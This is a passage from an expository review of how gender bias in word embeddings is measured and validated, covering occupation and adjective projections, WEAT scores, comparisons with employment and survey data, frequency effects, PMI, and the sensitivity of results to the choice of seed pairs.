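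| *he* | maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain, architect, financier, warrior, broadcaster, magician, fighter pilot, boss |

Most of the *she* list is predictable, and a review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, describes occupations as biased "in familiar ways". The *he* list is more surprising because it has no carpenter, mechanic or plumber, and several entries aren't jobs that a census would count. *Skipper* and *captain* probably rank so high because news articles use them for the leaders of sports teams. So the list reflects which men appear in the news as well as which jobs men do.

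To check that the pattern did not depend on one embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the same occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The two sets of projections had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.81, so an occupation that leans strongly female in one embedding is very likely to lean female in the other. Individual jobs can still rank quite differently in the two embeddings, which makes the order of the twelve words at either end less reliable than the broad division between female-leaning and male-leaning jobs. The agreement also does not show that stereotypes cause the pattern, because anything else that affects both embeddings would also produce it.

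### Softball, football and the receptionist

Gender can also affect how close two neutral words are to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias, and they illustrated it with an axis between two neutral words, *football* and *softball*. The five occupations furthest toward *softball* were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. Pitchers play softball, but the only obvious link between receptionists and softball is that writers associate both with women.

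To estimate how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender, the researchers delete the gender component from both, rescale them to length 1 and see how far the similarity falls. For unit vectors w and v, the gender share is

$$\beta(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v - \dfrac{w_\perp \cdot v_\perp}{|w_\perp|\,|v_\perp|}}{w \cdot v}$$

where w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of the vectors after the deletion. Suppose two words each have a projection of 0.3 on the gender axis and a cosine of 0.20 with each other. The gender axis contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to that cosine, which leaves 0.11. Each shortened vector has a squared length of 0.91, so rescaling gives 0.11/0.91, or about 0.12. The similarity has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, and the gender share is 40%.

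Gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between *softball* and *receptionist*. The share is 35% for *waitress*, 29% for *registered nurse*, 20% for *bookkeeper* and −1% for *pitcher*, whose similarity to *softball* rises slightly when the gender component is removed. Of these five occupations, only *pitcher* and *bookkeeper* remain in the top five after debiasing.

The gender share depends heavily on what else the two words have in common. If the two words in the invented example had a cosine of 0.50, the same projections of 0.3 would give a gender share of 10%. With a cosine of 0.10, they would give 89%. The 67% for *receptionist* and *softball* is therefore high partly because the words have little else in common. It does not mean that *receptionist* is 67% female, or that the bias is large.

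Readers would be least likely to expect this finding from the 2016 paper, because a ranking of jobs by gender doesn't show that *receptionist* also lies closer to one sport than the other. But this is a single case study, and the researchers chose the two sports as an illustration, so it shows that indirect bias can occur, not how common it is.

### Adjectives across a century

All of these plots describe one body of text. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared nine embeddings, each trained on American and other English-language texts from one decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. For each adjective, they measured its distance from the average of the male words and from the average of the female words, and took the difference. With unit vectors m and f for the two averages, the squared distances differ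 by a multiple of the projection:

$$|w - m|^2 - |w - f|^2 = 2\,w \cdot (f - m)$$

Their scores should therefore rank words in nearly the same order as a gender axis would. These were the adjectives closest to women:

| Decade | Top ten adjectives, strongest first |
|---|---|
| 1910 | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet, dreamy, indulgent, playful, mellow, sentimental |
| 1950 | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid, childish, soft, colorless, tasteless, agreeable |
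| 1990 | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring, emotional, protective, attractive, soft, tidy |

Much of the table matches the stereotype of each period, but not all of it. *Transparent*, *colorless* and *tasteless*, all in the 1950 list, might describe a liquid, and it isn't clear why *morbid* ranks near the top in 1990. *Maternal* is almost female by definition. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word. They report that *hysterical* fell from the top five in the 1920s to outside the top hundred in the 1990s, while *emotional* became more associated with women. In the Google News embedding, however, *hysterical* is still more strongly associated with women than *emotional* is.

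Garg and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from all the adjectives together. They correlated the scores from each decade with those from every other decade and plotted the results as a coloured grid. The grid has two blocks, which divide between the 1960s and the 1970s. The scores changed more between those two decades than between any other neighbouring pair, and they connect this change with the women's movement.

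A change in the kinds of books in the collection could also produce a break. Garg and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same embeddings with surnames in place of gendered words, which provides a partial check. For Asian surnames, the significant breaks came a decade before and a decade after the one for gender, and for Hispanic surnames the change was gradual. A shift in the collection that affected every group alike would have produced breaks at the same time. The different timing makes the women's movement a more plausible explanation but can't establish it, and Garg and colleagues call their work exploratory.

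The direction of change was unsurprising, but the embeddings also provided an estimate of its speed, which would be hard to get otherwise because few surveys of attitudes exist for most of the century. Words for competence, such as *intelligent* and *logical*, were strongly associated with men in the 1960s and then moved toward women by 0.005 per decade. At that rate, they would be equally associated with men and women shortly after 2020, though this projection extends well past the last of the four embeddings it is based on. Words about appearance, such as *attractive* and *ugly*, showed no significant change after the 1960s.

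### Traits in the language of children and adults

Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, trained separate embeddings on seven collections of text with more than 65 million words in total. Four were children's speech, parents' speech to children, children's books, and children's films and television. The other three were adult telephone conversations, books, and films and television. The children whose speech they used were about three years old on average.

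The researchers plotted 170 traits from most male to most female, with an error bar for each. To reduce the effect of double meanings, they grouped each trait with five synonyms, so that the score for *frank* would not reflect only men called Frank. For each word, they calculated the difference between its similarity to male words and its similarity to female words. A trait's score is the average of these differences divided by their spread, so a trait can score high because all six words lean slightly the same way.

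The most male traits overall were *strong*, *serious*, *frank*, *stable*, *independent* and *tough*. The most female were *retiring*, *pleasant*, *affectionate*, *gentle*, *shy* and *feminine*. These lists match the standard stereotype of capable men and warm women. Charlesworth and colleagues emphasise that the associations are widespread, because 72% of the traits scored beyond 0.1 in either direction, which they count as more than a small effect. Yet most individual traits' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

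Random error alone would put many traits beyond 0.1. In the same paper's tests of four well-known stereotypes, the estimates that combine all seven collections have standard errors of about 0.16. If the trait scores had errors of that size and no trait had any real lean, about 53% would still land beyond 0.1, so the 72% observed is weaker evidence than it seems. Only about 6% would land beyond 0.3, so the 29% the researchers found there is better evidence that many traits do lean.

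Results for single collections are much less stable. *Sly* is among the six most female traits in children's speech but among the six most male in children's books. *Sarcastic* is near the male end in children's films and television but near the female end in the adult versions. Occupations are steadier. *Nurse* is among the six most female jobs in six of the seven collections, and *pilot* is among the six most male in five. But *sheriff* is one of the most female jobs in children's speech, probably more because of the small amount of text than because of how young children see sheriffs.

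Charlesworth and colleagues found that 76% of traits lean female, and they suggest that people describe women more often because they treat men as the default. They also found that traits lean further toward women on average in the adult collections than in the children's, and took this to mean that children's language is more equal. But the scores are signed, so an average near zero could mean either that stereotypes are weak or that strong male and female ones cancel out.

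Charlesworth and colleagues found that parents' speech to young children did not tend to link women with home and men with work. They suggest this may be because parents at home often say that Mommy has to work or that Daddy is coming home soon. In the children's own speech, the link between women and good words was stronger than any of the three other stereotypes tested, but there was so little text that the differences could be due to chance. Prystawski et al. (2022) compared gender associations from embeddings of news and web text with 4,875 conversations between caretakers and children aged one to five. Words that lean female in the embeddings tended to be more common in speech to and by girls.

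### Positive words lean toward women

The link between women and positive words also appears in much larger embeddings. Rozado projected 3,623 words that earlier researchers had labelled positive or negative onto gender axes in seven widely used embeddings. On most axes, positive words tended to lie toward the female end and negative words toward the male end. The main exception was an axis built from first names, which gave a result close to neutral in five of the seven embeddings.

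This went against most earlier work on embeddings. Of the 26 papers on gender bias that Rozado found, 19 described a bias against women and none considered one against men. Psychologists had known since the 1990s of a similar effect, called "women are wonderful", in which people rate women more favourably than men. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that a favourable word can still do harm, because a strong link between women and *attractive* may come at the expense of a link between women and *professional*.

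Schmidt's map, where gender is spread evenly across praise and blame, is compatible with Rozado's result. The tendency Rozado found is mild, and a reader judging thousands of coloured points by eye could easily miss it. It also depends on which words the analyst projects. Rozado repeated the test with 16 other lists of positive and negative words and got the same result with most of them, but the 50 words used in the WEAT did not lean toward either end of the main male–female axis.

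## Do the positions agree with people's judgements and with employment figures?

Researchers compare the positions of words in the embedding with surveys of people's judgements and with statistics on how many women and men do each job. They need this outside check because a list of gendered jobs or adjectives can look convincing just because it contains the words readers expect.

### Crowd workers' judgements

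In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten US crowd workers to judge each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman rank correlation between these ratings and the occupations' projections on the *she*–*he* axis was 0.51, so the jobs people see as female usually lie further toward *she*, but many individual jobs are out of order. Some of the disagreement may come from the ratings, since ten people choosing among three options can't rank a few hundred jobs very finely.

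Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their ten seed pairs on two lists of words, one of words gendered by definition and one of words that crowd workers had suggested as gender stereotypes, such as *sewing* and *football*. *Daughter* and *son* sorted 91% of the stereotyped words correctly, *she* and *he* 89%, and *female* and *male* 75%. Across both lists and all ten pairs, accuracy ranged from 75% to 93%.

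Those percentages look much better than a correlation of 0.51, but they come from an easier test. A word only has to fall on the correct side of the midpoint, and the lists contain the words that most readily came to people's minds. The occupation ratings also covered jobs with little or no stereotype, whose order depends on small differences.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, took their method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words into categories by pressing keys, and they tend to be faster when two categories that they associate share a key. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines. The analyst picks two groups of words to compare, called targets (X and Y), and two groups that represent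 the attributes (A and B). The association of a single word w is

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

In one test, X was eight male names such as *John* and *Paul*, Y was eight female names such as *Amy* and *Joan*, A was eight career words and B was eight family words. The effect size is the difference between the two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation over all 16:

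$$\frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

To see whether chance could produce such a difference, the analyst splits the 16 names into two groups of eight in every possible way. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 12,870 splits give a larger difference than the real split into male and female names.

The WEAT effect size was 1.81, compared with 0.72 for the same words in an online IAT with 38,797 participants. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" of the WEAT are words, so the two figures have different meanings. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that the text is more than twice as stereotyped as the people. With two groups of equal size, the WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation of all the scores is at least half the gap between the group averages. A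 value of 1.81 means that the scores of the male and female names barely overlap. It doesn't show how large the differences in cosine are, since shrinking them all tenfold would leave the effect size unchanged.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job titles and job descriptions in two current embedding models and found stereotyped associations in both. The WEAT score depends on which words are in the lists. To measure how much, *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) repeatedly resampled its lists at random and recalculated the score for each year.

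A plot needs a score for each word, so Caliskan and colleagues also defined a single-word version, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT):

$$\text{WEFAT}(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)}{\text{std-dev}_{x \in A \cup B} \cos(w, x)}$$

A is eight female words and B is eight male words. The top line of the formula is, up to a constant factor, the word's projection on an axis computed from the two groups' averages. The subtraction is necessary because occupations close to one gender's words tend to be close to the other's too. Across 62 occupations, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.70 between closeness to female words and closeness to male words.

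Because of the denominator in its formula, the score reflects how consistently a word is closer to one group, whereas a projection reflects how much closer it is. A word with a cosine of 0.21 with every female word and 0.20 with every male word gets the maximum score of 2, and so does a word with cosines of 0.50 and 0.20.

### Occupations and the share of women in them

Caliskan and colleagues used this score to plot 50 occupations from a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The horizontal axis showed the percentage of women in each job in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the vertical axis showed the single-word score. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.90. Because the embedding had no vectors for phrases, the researchers shortened official job titles to a single, broader word, such as *engineer* for "chemical engineer", and dropped titles they couldn't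 shorten.

The same test on 50 first names that both women and men use, such as *Kelly* and *Jamie*, gave a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name. Hardly anyone has a stereotype about whether a Jamie ought to be a woman, so this suggests that an embedding can pick up demographic facts from text.

Other studies of occupations have found correlations weaker than 0.90. In the Google News embedding, Garg and colleagues found that the share of women in each occupation in 2015 explained 49.9% of the variance in the occupations' scores, a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for professional jobs alone was 0.77. Rekabsaz and colleagues found correlations of around 0.6 using Wikipedia text. The studies differ in their occupations, gender words, text and scoring, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most.

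Garg and colleagues also compared the embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s with census figures for the same period. The correlation was statistically significant in every decade, but only about 0.35 in the weakest. Jobs with equal numbers of women and men lay near zero in the Google News embedding but closer to the male words in the historical ones. The average over all occupations matched the census figures much more closely than individual jobs did, moving steadily toward the female words from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered those occupations.

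Employment figures can't be used to check adjectives, so Garg and colleagues used two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people scored adjectives by how strongly they associated them with men or women. For 230 adjectives, the survey scores explained as little as 9.5% of the variance in the embedding scores, a correlation of about 0.31. Garg and colleagues write that embeddings capture these stereotypes "although noisily". This is another reason to be careful with lists of the adjectives most associated with women in a given decade.

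### A survey of gender and class

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) asked 398 US crowd workers to rate 59 words, such as *steak*, from 0 for very feminine to 100 for very masculine. The workers also rated the words from working class to upper class and from white to African American. The list covered occupations, foods, clothing, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names. To compare the ratings with positions in word embeddings, the researchers projected the same words onto axes averaged from several word pairs, such as *man* and *woman* for gender or *rich* and *poor* for class.

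For gender, the survey ratings correlated with projections at 0.88 in the Google News embedding, 0.90 in a web embedding, 0.87 in a Wikipedia embedding and 0.78 in a books embedding. For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that respondents or writers may agree less among themselves about class, that the two groups may see class differently, or that pairs such as *rich* and *poor* may capture class less well than *man* and *woman* capture gender.

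The difference matters for plots that combine the two axes. For example, Kozlowski and colleagues plot sports by gender and class, with *softball* and *tennis* on the feminine side and *boxing* and *hockey* on the masculine side. Readers have much better grounds for trusting a sport's position on the gender axis than on the class axis.

### Whole states and countries

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019; a copy dated January 2026 is a late upload) compared places instead of words in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, so each dot on their plots is a country or a US region. They trained a separate embedding on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 US regions. In each embedding, they averaged the projections of a themed set of words, such as words about government, and compared the averages with statistics on gender gaps.

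| Themed words | Statistic | R² | Where the words lean more female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat (*dangerous*, *scary*) | Women's pay relative to men's, US | 0.51 | Women's relative pay is lower |
| Crime | Share of women among state legislators, US | 0.42 | The share is lower |
| Science subjects and alumni | Women's share of maths and computing degrees, US | 0.28 | The share is higher |
| Government | Women's political empowerment, 99 countries | 0.28 | The gender gap is smaller |

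R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. It never exceeded 0.09 for four sets of randomly chosen words, so the strongest results are unlikely to be chance. But they are probably somewhat inflated, because Friedman and colleagues let a program choose the best-fitting words in each set using a fifth of the places, then measured the fit on all the places, including that fifth. When the program could use every state to choose the words, the R² for threat words and pay rose from 0.51 to 0.61. With GloVe instead of word2vec, it was only 0.30 under the same conditions.

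The tweets may also represent some countries poorly. The sample for Mauritius had 98,000 tweets, compared with 10 million for each of the largest countries, and people who tweet in English may not represent a country that mostly speaks another language. Friedman and colleagues say their correlations don't establish causes. They suggest the result for threat words fits a theory that men assert dominance when they feel their masculinity is threatened, but a correlation between tweets and pay can't test that theory.

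*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* covers far more languages and points to a less simple relationship. It applied WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, using word lists for career versus family, maths versus liberal arts, and science versus arts. The stereotyped associations were stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries. These countries do not generally have the widest gender gaps, so a strong association in a country's text is poor evidence by itself that women there are worse off.

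### Why a good correlation doesn't vouch for a single dot

The correlation r describes a whole set of words, and it can be high even when many individual words are far from the fitted line. Suppose the share of women varies across occupations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and positions and shares follow a joint normal distribution. If we predict a job's share of women from its position, the typical error is 30 × √(1 − r²) points. The chance that two randomly chosen jobs are in the same order by position as by share of women is ½ + arcsin(r)/π.

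| Correlation with the share of women | Typical error for one job | Pairs of jobs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (Caliskan and colleagues) | 13 points | 86% |
| 0.71 (Garg and colleagues, Google News) | 21 points | 75% |
| 0.35 (Garg and colleagues, weakest decade) | 28 points | 61% |

Even with a correlation of 0.90, a job whose position on the plot corresponds to half female could easily be a third or two thirds female. With a correlation of 0.35, estimating a single job's share of women from its position is little better than guessing.

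The choice of words also affects the correlation. If random noise is why the correlation is 0.90 instead of 1, the same amount of noise would lower it to about 0.57 in a set of jobs whose shares vary by only 10 points. Kozlowski and colleagues chose words so that their ratings would vary widely, which tends to raise the correlation. Among pairs of words that respondents had rated clearly differently, the Google News embedding put more than 80% in the right order in most categories. On the race axis, it ordered every such pair of first names correctly but only 51.8% of the pairs of clothing items, which is close to chance. The survey ratings of the clothing items had barely differed.

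*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compares embeddings with a survey of 247 crowd workers about 57 kinds of people, such as *nurse*, *boss* and *thug*. The questions included a scale from "always male" to "always female". Embeddings matched the survey better for gender than for race, and were significantly more accurate for extreme beliefs and for beliefs that respondents shared. Joseph and Morgan conclude that one can be highly confident in embedding measures only for the most salient beliefs. It is therefore fairly safe to interpret the position of *nurse* at the far end of an axis, but not that of a job slightly to one side of the middle.

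*Guilt by Association* (2026) compared GloVe scores with hand-assigned gender labels for 124 concepts, and all 124 matched. These were easy cases, because most of the concepts came from lists that Caliskan and colleagues had already used to show strong gender associations in embeddings. The data also included 21 neutral concepts, such as *swimming*, which had no gender label to match.

Some mismatches have causes other than noise. *Captain* in news text often refers to sport, and a word's frequency can also shift its position. The official figure may also cover a broader category than the word. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) matched labour statistics to ratings of how male or female people consider each job. It had separate ratings for *writer* and *author*, but the statistics combined them.

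*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) gives a checklist for deciding whether a score from an embedding is a valid social measure. Looking over a few high-scoring and low-scoring words earns only partial credit for validity, and full credit requires something like a structured review by experts. A separate item requires a formal test of whether the scores are stable. By this standard, a plot that shows only the words at each end has been checked only informally.

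### Accuracy or stereotype?

Caliskan and colleagues call the link between occupations and gender "veridical", meaning that it reflects how women and men are distributed across jobs. On this reading, *nurse* is near *she* because most nurses are women, much as the position of *Jamie* reflects the gender of people with that name. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat such positions as stereotypes, which software built on the embedding could reproduce or even amplify. A correlation with employment figures can't show which reading is right, because people's stereotypes about jobs also tend to match who does them.

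The two readings make different predictions where belief and employment diverge. Garg and colleagues tested this with the crowd ratings from 2016. For the same set of occupations, the ratings explained 65.5% of the variance in the Google News scores, and the share of women explained 45.2%. An early version of their paper put both into one regression, in which the ratings remained a significant predictor and the share of women did not. (The ratings' correlation with the embedding is about 0.81 here, against the rank correlation of 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of occupations and measure.)

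Garg and colleagues then used each job's share of women to predict its rating and embedding score, and compared the predictions with the actual values. Jobs that people rated as more female than predicted also tended to lie further toward the female words than predicted. The two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.81. Errors in the employment figures could account for part of this. If an official category is broader than the word for the job, the ratings and the embedding may both depart from the official share in the same direction without any stereotype. Still, a correlation this high is good evidence that the embedding contains stereotypes as well as facts about employment. Text can also depart from the facts altogether. A 2025 study in *Nature* found that online text associates women with youth, although the census shows no matching age gap.

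Kozlowski and colleagues argue that embeddings are biased because they accurately reflect a biased culture. They give the example of techno, which music historians trace to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s. The embedding and survey respondents both place *techno* toward the white end of the race axis. Its position accurately reflects what people associate with techno but would mislead anyone who used it to infer who invented the genre.

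Whether the embedding counts as accurate or distorted depends partly on what one expects it to represent. For gender and occupations, the evidence suggests that it matches people's beliefs more closely than employment figures. The two are often hard to separate because beliefs can be accurate. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared people's answers about who does various domestic activities with outside data from the US, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The correlation was 0.94, though over only eight comparisons.

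An accurate association may still be unacceptable to use. Caliskan and colleagues note that stereotypes and employment may reinforce each other, and that a correlation in the data may come from an injustice that society could correct. If a search engine ranks John's web page above Mary's because most programmers are men, the ranking is unfair to Mary even if the statistic is accurate. Kozlowski and colleagues argue, however, that someone studying a culture should rarely debias an embedding, because the biased associations are part of the subject.

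## What besides stereotype can move a word along the axis?

*Nurse* may lie near *she* because of a stereotype or because most nurses are women. A word's position on the axis can also depend on things other than what people write about its subject, such as how common the word is, whether it has a second meaning, which seed words the analyst chose, and which random numbers training started from. In languages such as Spanish, grammatical gender can move it too.

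### Gender scores from a shuffled Wikipedia

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of frequency by randomly shuffling all the words in the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words. Each word still occurred as often as before, but its neighbours were now unrelated to its meaning. The researchers trained embeddings on five shuffled copies and averaged the results. Each word's score was its mean cosine with eight female words minus its mean cosine with eight male words, so the scores work like projections on an averaged gender axis.

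Shuffling destroys all associations, so every word should score about zero, but frequent words scored as male. With both word2vec and GloVe, the average score moved further toward the male words as frequency rose. From about 10,000 occurrences upward, the shift was large compared with the spread of the scores. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with word2vec.

Embeddings trained on ordinary text show a similar pattern. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia and newswire text, the 3,000 or so most frequent words tended to lean male, and less frequent words leaned female on average. In the Google News embedding, the large shift toward the male side affected only the 100 most frequent words. Few occupation words are that frequent, so frequency probably distorts a ranking of occupations less in Google News than in GloVe.

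Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores reflect a difference in frequency between the male and female seed words. In their Wikipedia corpus, the counts were:

| Female words | Occurrences | Male words | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | 3,517,570 | *he* | 11,815,189 |
| *her*, *hers* | 3,726,114 | *him*, *his* | 11,414,670 |
| *woman* | 236,954 | *man* | 443,881 |
| *daughter* | 294,043 | *son* | 541,828 |
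| *sister* | 179,511 | *brother* | 287,544 |
| *female* | 282,159 | *male* | 181,471 |
| *girl* | 141,616 | *boy* | 124,326 |

In total, the male words occur 24.8 million times and the female words 8.4 million times. This gap is itself a kind of bias, and counting is enough to measure it. A gender axis, however, is supposed to measure whether the text describes women and men in different contexts.

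### What happens when *he* becomes rarer

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), found that frequent words had high cosines with one another even in shuffled text. In a PCA of the shuffled-text vectors, the first two components mostly separated words by frequency. The researchers' explanation is that after one pass through the text, rare words have hardly moved from their random starting points, while frequent words have been updated many times. Frequent words also all appear among much the same random mixture of neighbours, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions. *He* is more frequent than *she*, which would bring other frequent words closer to *he*.

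The researchers tried 78 combinations of training settings for word2vec, GloVe and FastText, which builds word vectors partly from pieces of words. Word frequency affected similarity in all 78.

They then changed the frequency of *he* in ordinary, unshuffled text. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred 1 million times, then 100,000 and finally 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences with *he* still used it in the same kinds of context. The researchers scored 4,384 English words by their cosine with *she* minus their cosine with *he*, and the three methods reacted differently:

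- With word2vec, the most frequent words moved toward *she* and the others stayed roughly where they were.
- With FastText, words of every frequency moved toward *she*, until all of them leaned female.
- With GloVe, frequent words moved toward *she*, which was now the more frequent pronoun, and rare words moved toward *he*.

In GloVe, deleting enough sentences with *he* could reverse the ranking of words. *War*, *battle*, *new* and *art* could then score as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. Deleting sentences with *she* instead had the opposite effect in GloVe, but FastText behaved differently, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

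At the most extreme setting, *she* was over 300 times as frequent as *he*. In the full Wikipedia, *he* is only 3.4 times as frequent as *she*, so the distortion there should be much smaller. It could matter more in a specialised collection that rarely mentions one gender, or when comparing decades between which the balance of pronouns changed.

An analyst can check for an effect of frequency by plotting the scores of a large sample of words against the logarithm of their frequency. If scores tend to rise or fall with frequency, it makes more sense to compare an occupation's score with those of similarly frequent words than with zero. A stricter check is to train an embedding on a shuffled copy of the corpus, which shows how far frequency alone moves each word. To reduce the effect, Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing female and male seed words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating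 documents until the frequencies match. Matching is difficult with long seed lists, because duplicating a document changes the counts of several seed words at once.

### Pointwise mutual information

Another option is to go back to counting. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word x and a set of female words A, it is

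$$\text{PMI}(x, A) = \log \frac{P(x, A)}{P(x)\,P(A)} = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x)}$$

P(x, A) is the probability of finding x near any word in A, and P(x | A) is the probability of finding x in a position near one of those words. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021), "near" means within a window of ten words. To get a gender score, one subtracts the PMI for a set of male words, B:

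$$\text{PMI}(x, A) - \text{PMI}(x, B) = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}$$

The word's own frequency, P(x), cancels out. The male words' greater frequency doesn't matter either, because each probability is a share of the positions near its own set of words.

Unlike a cosine, the result can be read as a ratio of probabilities. In a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia, *nurse* scores 1.316. Since e^1.316 is 3.73, a word near one of the female words is 3.73 times as likely to be *nurse* as a word near one of the male words.

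PMI also comes with an approximate margin of error. If x occurs f_A times near the female words and f_B times near the male words, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A} + \frac{1}{f_B}}$$

Suppose a job title occurs 40 times near male words and 40 times near female words, in a corpus with three times as many positions near male words. The title is then three times as likely to occur at a position near a female word as at one near a male word, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 4.7 times. With 4,000 occurrences near each set of words, it would run from 2.9 to 3.1. The formula treats every co-occurrence as independent, but a single article about one nurse can supply dozens, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

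Valentini and colleagues compared PMI with embeddings on the occupations that Caliskan and colleagues used. The correlation with the share of women in each job was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. Giving more weight to occupations with more precise scores raised the PMI correlation to 0.79. In the later frequency experiments, PMI showed no clear dependence on word frequency in either the real or the shuffled Wikipedia. Frequency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason embeddings track employment, since PMI is largely free of frequency effects and tracks employment about as well.

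PMI is very noisy for rare words, and its logarithm is undefined when a word never occurs near one of the two sets, unless the analyst adds a small number to the count. Even in shuffled text, PMI leaned slightly male at every frequency. It also counts only words that occur near the listed gendered words. A text that always refers to a woman as *Mrs Lopez* or *the actress* contributes nothing unless those words are on the list, whereas an embedding can use the neighbours those words share with *she*.

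### What training adds to the counts

Shared neighbours can also exaggerate an association. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the log ratio of probabilities to calculate the projection each word would have if a word2vec embedding reproduced the corpus perfectly, then compared it with the word's actual projection. Negative projections here indicate a female association.

| Word | Expected from the corpus | In the embedding |
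|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| *housekeeper* | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| *doctor* | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| *architect* | −0.063 | 0.162 |

Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average distance from zero rose from 0.253 in the corpus to 0.450 in the embedding. For 200 randomly chosen frequent words, it hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The exact amplification is uncertain because the comparison relies on two constants that the researchers had to estimate. Still, *architect* leans slightly female in the counts and male in the embedding, so its position on the male side of a plot doesn't show that it occurs disproportionately near male words. Showing PMI scores next to the projections makes such cases easy to find.

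### A different pair, a different answer

Changing the seed pair can also move a word to the other side of zero. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) scored 320 occupations in the Google News embedding with each of the ten pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten. In the version of the score that keeps the word vectors' original lengths, *surgeon* leaned male with the pair *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*.

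Kappa measures agreement between two methods. It is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Across the ten pairs, kappa was 0.45 for the ordinary difference between cosines. Between the two versions of the score, with the pair held fixed, it was 0.83, so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice of formula.

Geometry helps explain why a word can change sides when a different pair defines the axis. The difference vectors of the ten pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. That is high for an embedding, where randomly chosen difference vectors average zero, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If words are spread evenly, a third of them (60/180) will fall on opposite sides of zero on two axes 60 degrees apart.

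When Zhang and colleagues replaced *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* in Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure, 28% of the occupations moved to the other side of the gender axis. Ethayarajh and colleagues had argued that this replacement would have a negligible effect.

Some of these changes must come from words with little gender lean moving slightly across zero. But in 69% of cases, switching the pair moved an occupation's score by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of scores across the vocabulary. Scores for words with strong associations are more reliable, since all ten pairs sorted most of these words correctly in tests by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

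The positions of trait words depend even more on the pair. Zhang and colleagues took 58 words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1970s that lists traits considered desirable in men, such as *assertive*, and in women, such as *compassionate*. The average kappa between the embedding and the inventory was 0.17. Kappa was 0.45 with *mother* and *father*, 0.35 with *she* and *he*, 0.07 with *woman* and *man*, and −0.08 with *girl* and *boy*. A change in stereotypes since the 1970s couldn't explain why pairs from the same embedding give such different results. So a plot of adjectives on a *woman*–*man* axis is weak evidence about stereotyped traits.

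Averaging over many pairs helps. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, used 23 pairs and mostly found acceptable consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. For k pairs whose scores have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

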